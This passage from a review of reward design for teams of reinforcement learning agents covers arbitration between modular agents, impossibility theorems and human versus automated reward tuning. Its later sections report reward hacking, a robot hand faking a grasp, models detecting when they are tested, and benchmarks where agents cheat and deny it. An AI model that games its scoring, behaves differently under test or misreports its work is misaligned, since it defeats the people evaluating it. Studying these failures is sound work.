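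Success also has to be common enough for the program to compare candidate rewards. In a competitive game, one side usually wins, however badly both play, so even beginners produce useful results. But if a rescue team never completes a rescue under any candidate reward, every candidate scores zero and the search can't rank them. Small differences are also hard to detect. Over 100 games, a team's win rate typically varies by about 5 percentage points through chance alone, so telling a 55% team from a 50% one takes several hundred games.

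A person could supply the score by watching the finished teams, as the committee that chose between versions of GT Sophy did. This avoids writing a formula but limits the search to a few candidates. At two minutes per video, watching one video for each of 3,240 rewards would take 108 hours.

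## Whether several goals can be combined into one reward

A program that searches for rewards needs a score, and a person who adjusts the strengths of rewards needs some idea of the right balance. Both require a way to compare one agent's goal with another's. Some advocates think this comparison is a fact to discover, and that a correct global reward therefore exists even if nobody has written it down. Others think it is a choice that nothing about the agents can settle. Most work on this question concerns agents that share one body, but the main theorems apply equally to separate bodies.

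### Two agents with different units

Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a bunny that has to find food and avoid a wolf. Two agents, FindFood and AvoidWolf, share its body. Suppose they have these Q-values for two moves:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| FindFood | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| AvoidWolf | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Sum with AvoidWolf × 10 | 4.0 | 6.2 |

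An arbitrator that chooses the action with the largest sum sends the bunny left. If another programmer had written AvoidWolf with rewards ten times as large, the bunny would go right, even though each agent would still prefer the same move.

Simpkins and Isbell wanted programmers to be able to reuse agents written by other people. Someone who takes AvoidWolf from a library has no reason to expect that it uses the same units as FindFood. Adding up the agents' Q-values works only if every programmer has used the same scale, which in effect means agreeing on a global reward in advance.

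An obvious repair is to rescale each agent's Q-values so that its best action is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0. Suppose a third agent, GoHome, joins the other two, and the rescaled values are:

| | Left | Right | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindFood | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| GoHome | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| AvoidWolf | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 2 | 2.8 | 0.5 |

The bunny goes right. Now suppose it can no longer stay where it is, so its only actions are left and right. After rescaling, FindFood and GoHome each give 1 to left and 0 to right, and AvoidWolf gives 0 to left and 1 to right. Left wins by 2 to 1, so removing an action that the bunny wasn't going to take has changed its choice between the other two.

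Marginal Revolution's *Popularizing Arrow's Theorem II* (2010) gives a similar example. Andy orders chocolate ice cream, hears that the shop is out of strawberry, and switches to vanilla. Such a switch would be strange in one person but is routine when groups choose. The bunny's switch has a reason, since the option of staying showed how weak FindFood's and GoHome's preferences between left and right were. But a designer could also change the bunny's behaviour by adding a disastrous action that no agent would choose.

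### Why no rule can ignore the units

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, showed that every other rule has some such defect too. They treated the agents as voters and the arbitrator as a voting system, then applied the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. For an arbitrator, the conditions are:

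- **Universality:** it can handle any set of agents.
- **Unanimity:** if every agent prefers the same action, it selects that action.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** its ranking of two actions depends only on how the agents value those two. Rescaling breaks this condition.
- **Scale invariance:** multiplying one agent's Q-values by a positive number doesn't change the choice. The plain sum breaks this one.
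- **Non-dictatorship:** no agent gets its way every time.

If there are at least three actions, no arbitrator can meet all five.

With two actions, a majority vote meets all of Arrow's conditions, given a fixed rule for ties. With three, majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose agent 1 ranks the actions A, B, C, agent 2 ranks them B, C, A, and agent 3 ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three agents prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every action loses to another. Majority voting therefore fails, and Arrow's theorem proves that every other rule also violates at least one of the conditions when there are three or more actions. The bunny has four actions and Humphrys's house robot had nine, so the theorem applies to both.

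The result needs a slightly stronger version of scale invariance than the one in the list. If all Q-values are positive, an arbitrator could multiply them instead of adding them. In the first table, left would score $1.0 \times 0.3 = 0.30$ and right $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$. Multiplying AvoidWolf's values by ten changes these scores to 3.0 and 1.2, so left still scores higher.

However, the product depends on the zero point of each agent's scale. Giving FindFood an extra constant reward at every step would raise all its Q-values equally and leave its policy unchanged. If the Q-values rose by 10, the products would be $11.0 \times 0.3 = 3.3$ and $10.2 \times 0.6 = 6.12$, and the bunny would go right. The impossibility holds when the arbitrator must ignore both the size of an agent's units and their zero point, since the only information left is which of two actions each agent prefers.

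The theorem doesn't apply when a designer sets strengths by hand, because doing so gives up scale invariance. If the new AvoidWolf has rewards ten times as large, the designer can set its strength to 0.1 and restore the old behaviour. The strength supplies an exchange rate between the agents' rewards, which a scale-invariant arbitrator has to ignore. So the theorem shows that combining goals sensibly requires more information than the agents' separate preferences.

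### An arbitrator with its own reward

Simpkins and Isbell instead gave up non-dictatorship. Bhat and colleagues had proposed a "benevolent dictator", an agent that decides which of the others to obey, but didn't specify how it should decide. In Simpkins and Isbell's method, Arbi-Q, an arbitrator learns to make this choice from its own reward. It picks an agent in each state, and the bunny performs that agent's preferred action. This closely resembles the switch in Lin's hierarchical Q-learning. The arbitrator doesn't use the agents' Q-values, so the units of those values can't affect its choice.

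The table shows the rewards for one step. Simpkins and Isbell also used the arbitrator's reward to score the bunny.

| Event | FindFood | AvoidWolf | Sum of the two | Arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bunny eats | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The wolf catches the bunny | −0.1 | −1.0 | −1.1 | 0 |

Arbi-Q and an arbitrator that adds up Q-values, as in Q-decomposition, reached similar scores with the original rewards. When AvoidWolf's rewards were multiplied by 10, the adding arbitrator settled at a lower score, while Arbi-Q did as well as before.

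The experiment confirms that Arbi-Q is insensitive to units, but it was an unusually easy case for showing that sums are sensitive to them. Dividing the original sum by 2.2 and adding 0.5 gives exactly the score, so the adding arbitrator was already learning from the score in other units. After the multiplication, being caught lowered the sum by 11 relative to an uneventful step, while a meal still raised it by only 1.1, so the arbitrator was pursuing a different goal from the one it was scored on. Anyone who knew the score could have fixed this by giving the multiplied reward a strength of 0.1.

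Arbi-Q requires someone to write the arbitrator's reward. Simpkins and Isbell consider this a small burden but acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to do it. They suggest asking why the agent does each of its jobs, or imagining the score in a video game. Their own reward, "LiveLongProsper", shows how easy it is to introduce a questionable trade-off by accident. Compared with an uneventful step, a meal earns the bunny 0.5 more and being caught earns it 0.5 less. Since a caught bunny reappears elsewhere, being eaten once in exchange for two extra meals counts as an improvement.

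Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a practical weakness in Arbi-Q. In their version of the bunny's world, the wolf nearly always chases the bunny. The bunny ignores the wolf when FindFood has control and the food when AvoidWolf does. The best move may be a compromise that neither agent ranks first, and Arbi-Q can't choose it. Arbi-Q learned slowly and settled on poorer behaviour in all three of their test tasks.

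In their alternative, GRACIAS, an arbitrator learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each agent in each state. It adds up the weighted Q-values and takes the action with the highest total. The plain sum is the special case where all the weights are equal, and Arbi-Q is the special case where one agent gets all the weight. GRACIAS worked with every set of units they tried, and it learned good policies faster than Arbi-Q.

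However, it still learns the weights from a global reward, and a standard learner that used only that reward eventually did about as well in these tasks. Given a global reward, the separate agents mainly reduced training time.

### A weighted sum without the weights

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives more support to designers who want a single reward. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states it for several agents' preferences and one combined preference. It has two main conditions:

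- Each preference, including the combined one, meets the standard requirements for rational choice under uncertainty. For instance, it must rank all prospects consistently, and mixing an equal chance of some third prospect into two others must not reverse their order.
- If every agent is indifferent between two prospects, so is the combined preference.

The combined value must then be a weighted sum of the agents' values, plus a constant:

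$$V = c + \sum_i w_i V_i.$$

The same weights apply in every state. GRACIAS is consistent with this even though it changes its weights from state to state, because it uses those weights to choose good actions, while the global reward still determines which actions are good.

The theorem shows that the combined preference is a weighted sum, but it doesn't determine the weights. If a programmer multiplies AvoidWolf's values by 10, dividing its weight by 10 gives the same combined preference, so a weight has no meaning until the units are fixed. Even then, every choice of weights meets the two conditions. For the two robots that could help each other, Harsanyi's conditions allow both the strength that led to mutual help and the one that left A helping alone. They also allow negative weights, which Pitis permits in case one of the preferences is malicious. A stronger version of the second condition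 requires the weights to be positive.

Harsanyi's theorem is consistent with Bhat and colleagues' result. The theorem describes a combined preference for one set of agents, whose values can be in any units as long as the weights match. Bhat and colleagues asked for a single rule that works for any agents without such weights. Together, the results suggest that a global reward can exist for a given designer, but that the designer has to supply part of it.

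The second condition can also be disputed. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a robot spends the day on A's goal, which gives A 10 and B nothing, or on B's goal, which gives B 10 and A nothing. The alternative gives each of them 5 for certain. Each agent expects 5 either way and is indifferent, so the combined preference must be indifferent too. A designer who prefers the certain option because it neglects neither goal has to reject one of the conditions.

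### Attending to every goal

Humphrys objected to weighted sums for a similar reason. The designer of the house robot wants a high total, but also wants the robot to do every job at some point. Suppose the robot can spend each day on either dirt or strangers, for 10 points either way. With equal weights, two days on dirt earn 20 points, the same as one day on each. With unequal weights, the best plan is to spend every day on the same job. No choice of weights therefore makes doing both jobs better than doing only one.

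This problem is often milder in practice, because most jobs have diminishing returns. Once the robot has picked up the nearby dirt, another hour of cleaning gains little, so watching for strangers will add more to a plain sum of the rewards. The objection matters most when one job can absorb all the robot's time.

One reply is to add constraints, such as a minimum of 5 points for each job every two days. The designer can then set each minimum in that job's own units, without deciding how much dirt is worth one stranger. But if the robot can't meet all the minimums at once, the designer has to compare the jobs after all to decide which minimum matters most.

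Another option is to maximise the lowest total reward among the jobs. Over two days, alternating makes the lowest total 10 points, while neglecting either job makes it zero. The rule has to use totals over time, because one job earns zero on any single day. The result also depends heavily on the units of reward. If a programmer multiplied the rewards for strangers by 10, the robot would spend ten days on dirt for every day on strangers. Under a strict version of the rule, the robot would also give up any amount of progress on one job for a tiny gain in the job with the lowest total.

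Humphrys's bidding methods follow this idea by letting the agent with the most to lose in each state choose the action. They don't guarantee attention to every job either, because an agent with a very low strength may almost never win. Humphrys concluded that a definitive test should go beyond a weighted sum and explicitly penalize ignoring a job.

Such a penalty can be part of an ordinary reward if the robot has enough memory. The designer could add a flag for each job to record whether the robot has done it today, and subtract points at the end of the day for every job it missed. Humphrys's claim therefore holds for weighted sums of the agents' existing rewards, but not for every possible reward. Adding eight flags, however, would multiply the house robot's 1.2 million states by 256, to about 307 million, and the robot would also need a clock.

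### Goals with different time horizons

Harsanyi's theorem concerns choices made at one moment. Pitis shows that when agents discount the future at different rates, even a weighted sum of their utilities can lead a robot to make plans that it never carries out.

In Pitis's example, an agent chooses at every step between work and play. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, so it is mostly about today. Work gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding up the two discounted totals gives:

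| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | $0.5/(1-0.5) = 1.00$ |
| Always work | $0.3/(1-0.9) = 3.00$ |
| Play once, then always work | $0.5 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.20$ |
| Play twice, then always work | $0.5 + 0.25 + 0.9^2 \times 3 = 3.18$ |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever. But the situation is the same at the next step, so the agent again calculates that it should play once and then work. It therefore puts off work at every step, which is the worst plan in the table.

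Pitis proves this more generally. Suppose two plans are equally good for the first goal but not for the second. The combined preference between them depends only on the second goal, so it must discount delays at the second goal's rate. Swapping the goals shows that it must also discount at the first goal's rate. If the rates differ, no reward that depends only on the current state and action can meet all of Pitis's conditions. These are essentially Harsanyi's conditions plus a requirement that the agent still prefers tomorrow what it plans today.

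The remedy is for the agent to store a weight for each goal and multiply it by that goal's discount factor after every step. If both weights start at 1, then after one round of play they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from now on is worth $0.9 \times 3 = 2.70$, while playing once more and then working is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 3 = 2.68$. Work is now slightly better, and its advantage grows as the weight on play shrinks, so the agent keeps to its plan.

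This makes the agent consistent by binding it to its initial preferences, which is a drawback if people's wishes change. Pitis therefore also suggests letting the influence of old preferences fade. In one version of the example, the designer's wishes shift over ten steps from constant play to occasional play. An agent that ignores its earlier plans plays for five steps and then once every ten. With slow fading, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays once every ten. With no fading, it plays once and then works for ever. The preferences don't determine the rate of fading, so someone has to choose it.

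Designers can avoid the problem by using one discount factor for every goal, as most multi-agent systems do. Pitis points out that designers usually assume a common discount factor without justifying it. For instance, there is no reason to expect a married couple who share a household robot to be equally patient. Pitis's evidence consists of proofs and a small worked example, so it is unclear how much harm a common discount factor does in practice.

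### Can a reward express any goal?

A broader claim, the reward hypothesis, underlies these disputes. The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton stated in 2004 that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If this is true, a designer with several goals can always, in principle, write one reward for all of them.

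Abel and colleagues (DeepMind, 2021) give a counterexample in which a robot moves around an obstacle in the middle of a grid. The designer accepts only two policies, always going clockwise and always going counterclockwise. No reward that depends only on the current state and action can rank both policies above all the others.

If both policies earn the highest possible reward from every square, then either direction is a best move in every square, and a robot that shuttles back and forth between two squares earns just as much. If one of the policies doesn't, the designer can change its move in one square without lowering its reward. The designer also rejects the resulting policy, but it ranks at least as high as an accepted one.

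The state omits the direction in which the robot was already moving. Adding it solves the problem, as adding memory did for Humphrys's neglected jobs and Pitis's procrastinator. These examples are strong evidence that simple rewards on a fixed set of states are not always sufficient. They do not refute the broader hypothesis, because a designer can usually enlarge the state.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out what a set of goals must be like for the hypothesis to hold, but neither confirmed nor refuted it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long overview of the field, accordingly treats the hypothesis's truth as depending on what one means by "goals and purposes".

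*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward can only express goals that are all comparable on a common measure. Memory doesn't remove this requirement. A reward gives every outcome a number, so one outcome must be better than another or exactly as good. A designer might have no preference between a safer house and a cleaner one without thinking they are equally good, but any reward function will either rank one above the other or treat them as equal.

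### Committees that have no single utility

A group can have gaps of this kind even when none of its members do. The researcher John Wentworth once argued that a committee whose members can each veto a change behaves sensibly without maximising any single quantity. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this in *Why Not Subagents?* with two people who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one.

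| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Value to John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Two people sharing a pizza will swap one topping for another only if both prefer the new one. They won't swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom, because one of them objects each time. The same goes for anchovy and pepperoni. If refusing to swap in either direction meant that two toppings were equally good, all three would be equal. But both people prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so giving each topping a single number can't describe their choices. Still, nobody can exploit them through a series of swaps that ends at the topping they started with, because every swap they accept makes both of them better off.

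Wentworth later changed his mind, and the same post explains why. John and David can do better by making a contract before any offers arrive. John agrees to accept anchovy in place of mushroom, and David agrees to accept pepperoni in place of anchovy. They may need to make each promise binding only with a certain probability, chosen so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. Overall, the contract replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, which is worth one point more to each of them.

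With both promises in force, the pair ranks the toppings in the order sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. A single set of numbers can describe that ranking. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that members of such a committee have an incentive to become a single utility maximiser.

The argument shows that a committee can gain from a common scale, but it doesn't identify a uniquely correct one. Suppose John's values get weight $w$ and David's get $1-w$. Mushroom is then worth $1+w$, pepperoni $2+w$ and anchovy $3-2w$. Any $w$ between 1/3 and 2/3 gives the contract's ranking. Anchovy beats pepperoni below that range, and mushroom beats anchovy above it. Wentworth and Lorell accept that choosing among possible contracts is a bargaining problem. They also assume that the members agree about which offers are likely and can make binding contracts, and they present their argument as an intuitive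 sketch rather than a full proof.

### What would settle the disagreements

An experiment could help settle whether a correct balance exists, which more theorems probably won't do. Several people could independently set the strengths for the same robot, each starting from different values and watching the same kinds of situations. If they arrived at much the same behaviour, that would be evidence of a shared standard that a global reward could capture. If each person reliably returned to their own balance, the strengths would express personal preferences. If the same person settled on a different balance every week, even a single designer might not have a stable reward to find.

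A similar test could detect missing preferences. Suppose a designer can't choose between a safer house and a cleaner one. If the two are equally good, making the cleaner house slightly cleaner still should lead the designer to prefer it. If the designer still can't choose, the outcomes may not be comparable on one scale, although the designer may just not have noticed such a small difference.

The useful way to test weighted sums is the comparison Humphrys asked for, which judges systems on the jobs they neglect as well as on total score. It should include a learner whose state records which jobs it has done. If that learner attends to every job with a reasonable amount of training, the limits of simple sums are mainly an engineering problem. To follow up Pitis's result, researchers would instead need to measure how much users lose when a robot applies one discount factor to goals that the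 users discount differently.

Two people may understand the consequences and still want different balances between the goals, and none of these experiments could resolve that disagreement. If they share a robot, they need to vote, bargain or let an owner decide.

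## Where observers and scores go wrong

People can agree on what a team of agents should do and still write a reward that leads to something else. A person watching the agents can catch the mistake by spotting bad behaviour that no formula covers. A program can apply the same score to thousands of agents and detect differences too small for a person to see. Most of the evidence on how these checks fail comes from single agents, but teams have the same problems and more behaviour to check.

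### How well experts tune rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people with training in the field, mostly graduate students, design a reward. Each had an hour to train the simulated animal from Singh and colleagues' experiments, choosing a learning algorithm, its settings and the four reward values. The animal scores a point whenever it isn't hungry, but it can't eat while it is thirsty.

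Of the final rewards, 53% failed to encode the task, so even an animal that learned perfectly from them would sometimes score lower than it could have. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards worked, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners.

Most of the experts set the values by asking how good each situation was, and few considered how rewards add up over time. One chose these values:

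| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

Under this reward, the animal's best plan is to stay at the water and drink forever, which earns it 0.3 on most steps. In the smaller of the study's two grids, the food can be nine steps away. Thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, so the animal has only a $0.9^9$, or 39%, chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty. If it gets thirsty on the way, it loses 1 for every step it spends hungry and thirsty.

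The experts also tended to fit their rewards to one learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues used three standard algorithms to retest the rewards of 22 experts who had tried more than one reward and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layout. Fifteen of the 22 had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of the algorithms. In a separate test of 107 of the experts' rewards, one reward earned a total score of 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and only 107 with A2C.

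Automated search has the same weakness. Booth and colleagues also tested 5,196 rewards without human judgement, using Q-learning with discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5. A reward's rank at one discount factor was almost unrelated to its rank at another, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. The reward that a program picks as best for one learner may therefore be poor for another. In a team, each agent's learning conditions also include its partners, and Su and colleagues warn that a reward tuned to the current partners may fail when those partners change.

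The study is good evidence that people struggle to turn a goal into numbers, at least in an hour and on this task. It doesn't test whether they can recognise bad behaviour, as Humphrys's proposal requires.

### Rewards that favour a crash

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. For nine of the rewards, they could calculate the totals for two imaginary drives, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher total.

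They then asked how often a car could crash before its reward favoured staying parked. Suppose a completed drive earns 100, a crash halfway earns −50 and staying parked earns 0. If $p$ is the probability of completing the drive, driving and parking are equally good when

$$100p - 50(1-p) = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1/3.$$

This reward would favour driving even if the car crashed on 60% of its trips. None of the nine real rewards required a car to drive as safely as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one of them was for a racing game. The strictest would still favour driving at about 2,000 times the crash rate per kilometre that Knox and colleagues estimated for those drivers.

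All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. This probably caught the most obvious problems, since the review found no cars driving in circles to collect reward. But an observer sees only what the current agent does in the situations it meets. Watching a car drive down a clear road can't show whether its reward would favour a crash over stopping.

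Tuning by eye can encourage weak penalties. An untrained driving agent crashes so often that a realistic crash penalty may teach it not to move at all, so a designer who wants to see progress has a reason to lower the penalty. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

### Behaviour that only looks right

When a person's judgements become the reward, agents learn to produce whatever the person approves of, which may not be what the person wants. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents using people's comparisons of one- or two-second clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand from this project that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to move in front of it instead, which looked like a grasp from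 the camera's position.

The hand could learn to fake a grasp without any concept of deception, because observers approved fake and real grasps alike when the two looked the same in the video. The researchers addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help observers judge depth.

Some language models can also tell when they are being tested. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the 12 models in Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues' *EvalDetectBench* (2026) would pick out the test about 76% to 89% of the time. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Without being asked, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

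### Why a stronger search finds more errors

A search keeps the candidates with the highest scores, including any that score highly because the score is wrong. Suppose that one candidate reward in 1,000 leads agents to a loophole that beats every honest score. The chance that a search of $N$ random candidates includes at least one of these is $1 - 0.999^N$:

| Candidates tried | Chance of finding the loophole |
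|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,800 | 83% |

The last row is the largest number of evaluations in one of Humphrys's genetic searches. In this example, a person who tries ten settings is safer only because they try so few, and they would also miss most of the good settings. A genetic search is riskier than random sampling because it copies and refines any loophole it finds.

The agents' own learning is also a search, and it gets stronger with larger networks and more training. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards. With five of the nine, more capable agents did worse on the true objective, and in four of those cases their performance fell suddenly.

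In one of the harmful cases, the designer wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car from a side road onto a motorway, but larger ones learned to stop the car before it merged. A designer who tested this reward only on small networks would have missed the problem. If 19 cars are on the motorway at 30 metres per second, and letting one more car in slows everyone to 28, stopping the extra car instead gives an average of $19 \times 30 / 20 = 28.5$. The reward is higher, although one car never arrives.

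### Hide-and-seek

A similar surprise occurred with teams of agents with separate bodies. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained one to three hiders against one to three seekers in a simulated world with walls, boxes and ramps. Each hider received a reward of 1 when all the hiders were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite.

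The designers also took away 10 points from agents that went too far outside the play area. Pan and colleagues note that without this penalty, the hiders learned to run away endlessly, which satisfied the reward but wasn't what the designers intended.

Within the play area, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps far from their shelters. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last new strategy. More than 200 million games later, the seekers began to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. They could do this because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground, and a box it was holding moved with it.

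The team reward could not reveal the error in the seekers' behaviour, because they were rewarded for finding the hiders by any method. People could recognise the behaviour as strange as soon as they saw it, but it appeared only after 380 million games, so they had to still be watching by then.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, 16 of them new and from the researchers involved. The collection shows how varied the failures are, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are because it excludes uneventful training runs.

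### How often AI agents cheat

Recent benchmarks measure the frequency directly by giving language-model agents a task and an opportunity to cheat. In one test from Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, an agent has to work out where someone took a photograph from visual clues. The image's metadata points to a file with the answer, and opening that file counts as cheating. Across ten kinds of task, the overall rates for nine agents ranged from 11.2% to 77.9%. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the company launched in December 2026, uses 25 other scenarios. Its rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Three models appear in both:

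| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

How often AI agents cheat depends heavily on the test, but cheating is clearly common in some current models. On the machine-learning tasks in *BAITBENCH* (2026), cheating rates ranged from 20.8% to 76.1%, while the highest rate in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) was 13.9%. Cheating on a chess task fell sharply when Phan and colleagues changed one sentence of the instructions.

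Telling agents not to cheat helps only somewhat. Phan and colleagues found that adding "Don't cheat!" could substantially reduce cheating but did not reliably prevent it, and a warning in *BAITBENCH* lowered the rate by about 6 percentage points. Asking agents afterwards whether they cheated isn't reliable either. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in a British government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks and most would not admit it.

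More attempts also give agents more chances to find a shortcut. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember earlier games. They often needed several games to find the hidden solution. After using it once, they were much more likely to use it again.

These benchmarks mostly test one agent at a time, after training, with a shortcut that the researchers planted. They don't measure how often a reward search settles on a bad reward. Phan and colleagues report a more direct example, in which Anthropic rolled back a training run after agents learned, among other things, to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The benchmarks also matter for searches in which a language model writes the rewards, because a model that can read or change the scoring code may be able to raise the score without improving the team.

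### What each approach costs

The available figures come from different tasks, so they indicate scale rather than which method is cheaper for the same result.

| Procedure | Human time | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Write a reward for a simulated backflip | 2 hours | not reported |
| Compare clips of backflips | under 1 hour for 900 comparisons | about 70 hours of simulated experience |
| Compare clips of an Atari game | up to 5 hours for 5,500 comparisons | one run |
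| Tune a reward by trial and error | 1 hour | about 4 rewards per expert |
| Test every reward on a list of 5,196 | not reported | 51,960 runs for each setting |

The first three rows come from OpenAI and Christiano and colleagues, and the last two from Booth and colleagues, who used simple Q-learning to train ten agents on each of the 5,196 rewards. With neural networks, each agent took 3 to 11 minutes to train, so the same search would have taken 108 to 397 days, training one agent at a time. Booth and colleagues tested only 107 rewards with neural networks.

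People therefore need far fewer training runs, mainly because they can identify what is wrong, while a score measures only how well an agent did. But a search also takes human time that papers seldom report. Someone has to write the score, check the winning agents, and fix the score if those agents have exploited it, as Humphrys did after the house robot learned to hop on and off its plug.

### Which faults each can see

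| Fault | A person watching | An automated score |
|---|---|---|
| Agents exploit an error in the score | often obvious | counts as success |
| Agents look successful but aren't | easy to miss | visible if the simulator records the true result |
| A serious failure happens once in 1,000 runs | easy to miss | visible if the score includes it and there are enough runs |
| The failure happens only in new situations | invisible | invisible |

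Human observers are especially likely to miss rare failures. If a car crashes on one drive in 1,000, someone who watches 100 drives has a 90% chance of seeing no crash at all. A program can run 10,000 drives and count about ten crashes, but only if someone thought to include crashes in the score.

Human feedback can also contain information that a score lacks. In the Atari racing game Enduro, passing other cars earns points, but an untrained agent rarely passes one by chance. Observers approved of any progress towards passing, and agents trained on their judgements did better than agents trained on the game's points with a comparable algorithm. In another Atari game, Qbert, agents trained on human judgements never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of the game were confusing to judge.

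A person watching a team of robots may see that two of them are blocking each other when the score shows only a slow delivery. But one person can't follow 100 agents at once, while a program can record what each of them does.

### Letting a program propose and people veto

The two approaches miss different faults, so it makes sense to combine them. M3HF did this by having people suggest changes and using a score to check them. The reverse arrangement has a program suggest rewards and gives people a veto. Su and colleagues recommend human approval of reward changes where safety is critical. With the checks that Knox and colleagues propose, such a procedure could go like this:

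1. People describe pairs of outcomes with an obvious order, such as a parked car and a crashed one.
2. A search or a language model proposes rewards, and the program discards any that put a pair in the wrong order. This step needs no training.
3. The program trains agents on the remaining rewards and keeps the ones that score best.
4. People watch the finalists and reject any that behave badly. Each rejection gives them a new pair to add to the list.

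The program can also help choose what people watch. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on the same human judgements and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. This focuses human time on the least certain predictions, although in some tasks it worked less well than choosing clips at random. Booth and colleagues point to a related method that looks for environments where a reward encourages the wrong behaviour and shows them to the designer.

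An observer's veto gives less protection than it seems to when the score is faulty. Suppose an observer rejects 80% of flawed agents and no good ones. If one in ten candidates is flawed, only about 2% of the approved agents will be flawed. But a search with a faulty score favours flawed agents. If nine of its ten finalists are flawed, the same observer will approve an average of 1.8 of them along with the one good agent, so about 64% of the approved agents will be flawed. When people reject most of the finalists, they should therefore suspect the score and repair it before they approve any of the rest.

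Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, a task reward that states the task and a learning reward that helps the agents learn. In a combined procedure, people could control the task reward, while the search could change only the learning reward. This would stop the search from redefining success, but it would not correct a mistake in the original task reward.

### A fair comparison

None of these studies compares adjustment by eye with automated search on the same agents. The house robot would be a good first test, because its eight agents can keep their Q-values while a designer or a program changes their strengths.

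Researchers could recruit 60 designers and assign them at random to three groups of 20. One group would watch the robot and adjust its strengths by hand, another would write a score and run a search, and the third would combine the two. Every designer would get the same number of working hours and simulated steps. A person can't watch 126 million steps, and a program may need nearly all of them, so the researchers should repeat the comparison with several step limits. The designers who use search would have to write their own score, because giving them the formula that decides the final result would remove the hardest part of their job.

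The final tests should use situations that no designer saw while tuning, such as new house layouts and more frequent fires. Some of the robots should also learn with a different algorithm, because rewards transferred so badly between algorithms in Booth and colleagues' study. New judges, who don't know which group produced which robot, would compare recordings from several angles. Because judges can be fooled too, a program would separately count events such as long-burning fires. The researchers could also plant known errors in the simulator and count how many each group finds.

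If the hand-adjusted robots pleased the judges but let more fires burn, that would suggest their behaviour only looked right. If the robots from the search did best in the familiar houses but fell behind in the new ones, the search had probably fitted the strengths too closely to its training conditions. The experiment should then be repeated with a team of robots with separate bodies, where an observer has much more to watch and a score can credit or blame the wrong robot in more ways.
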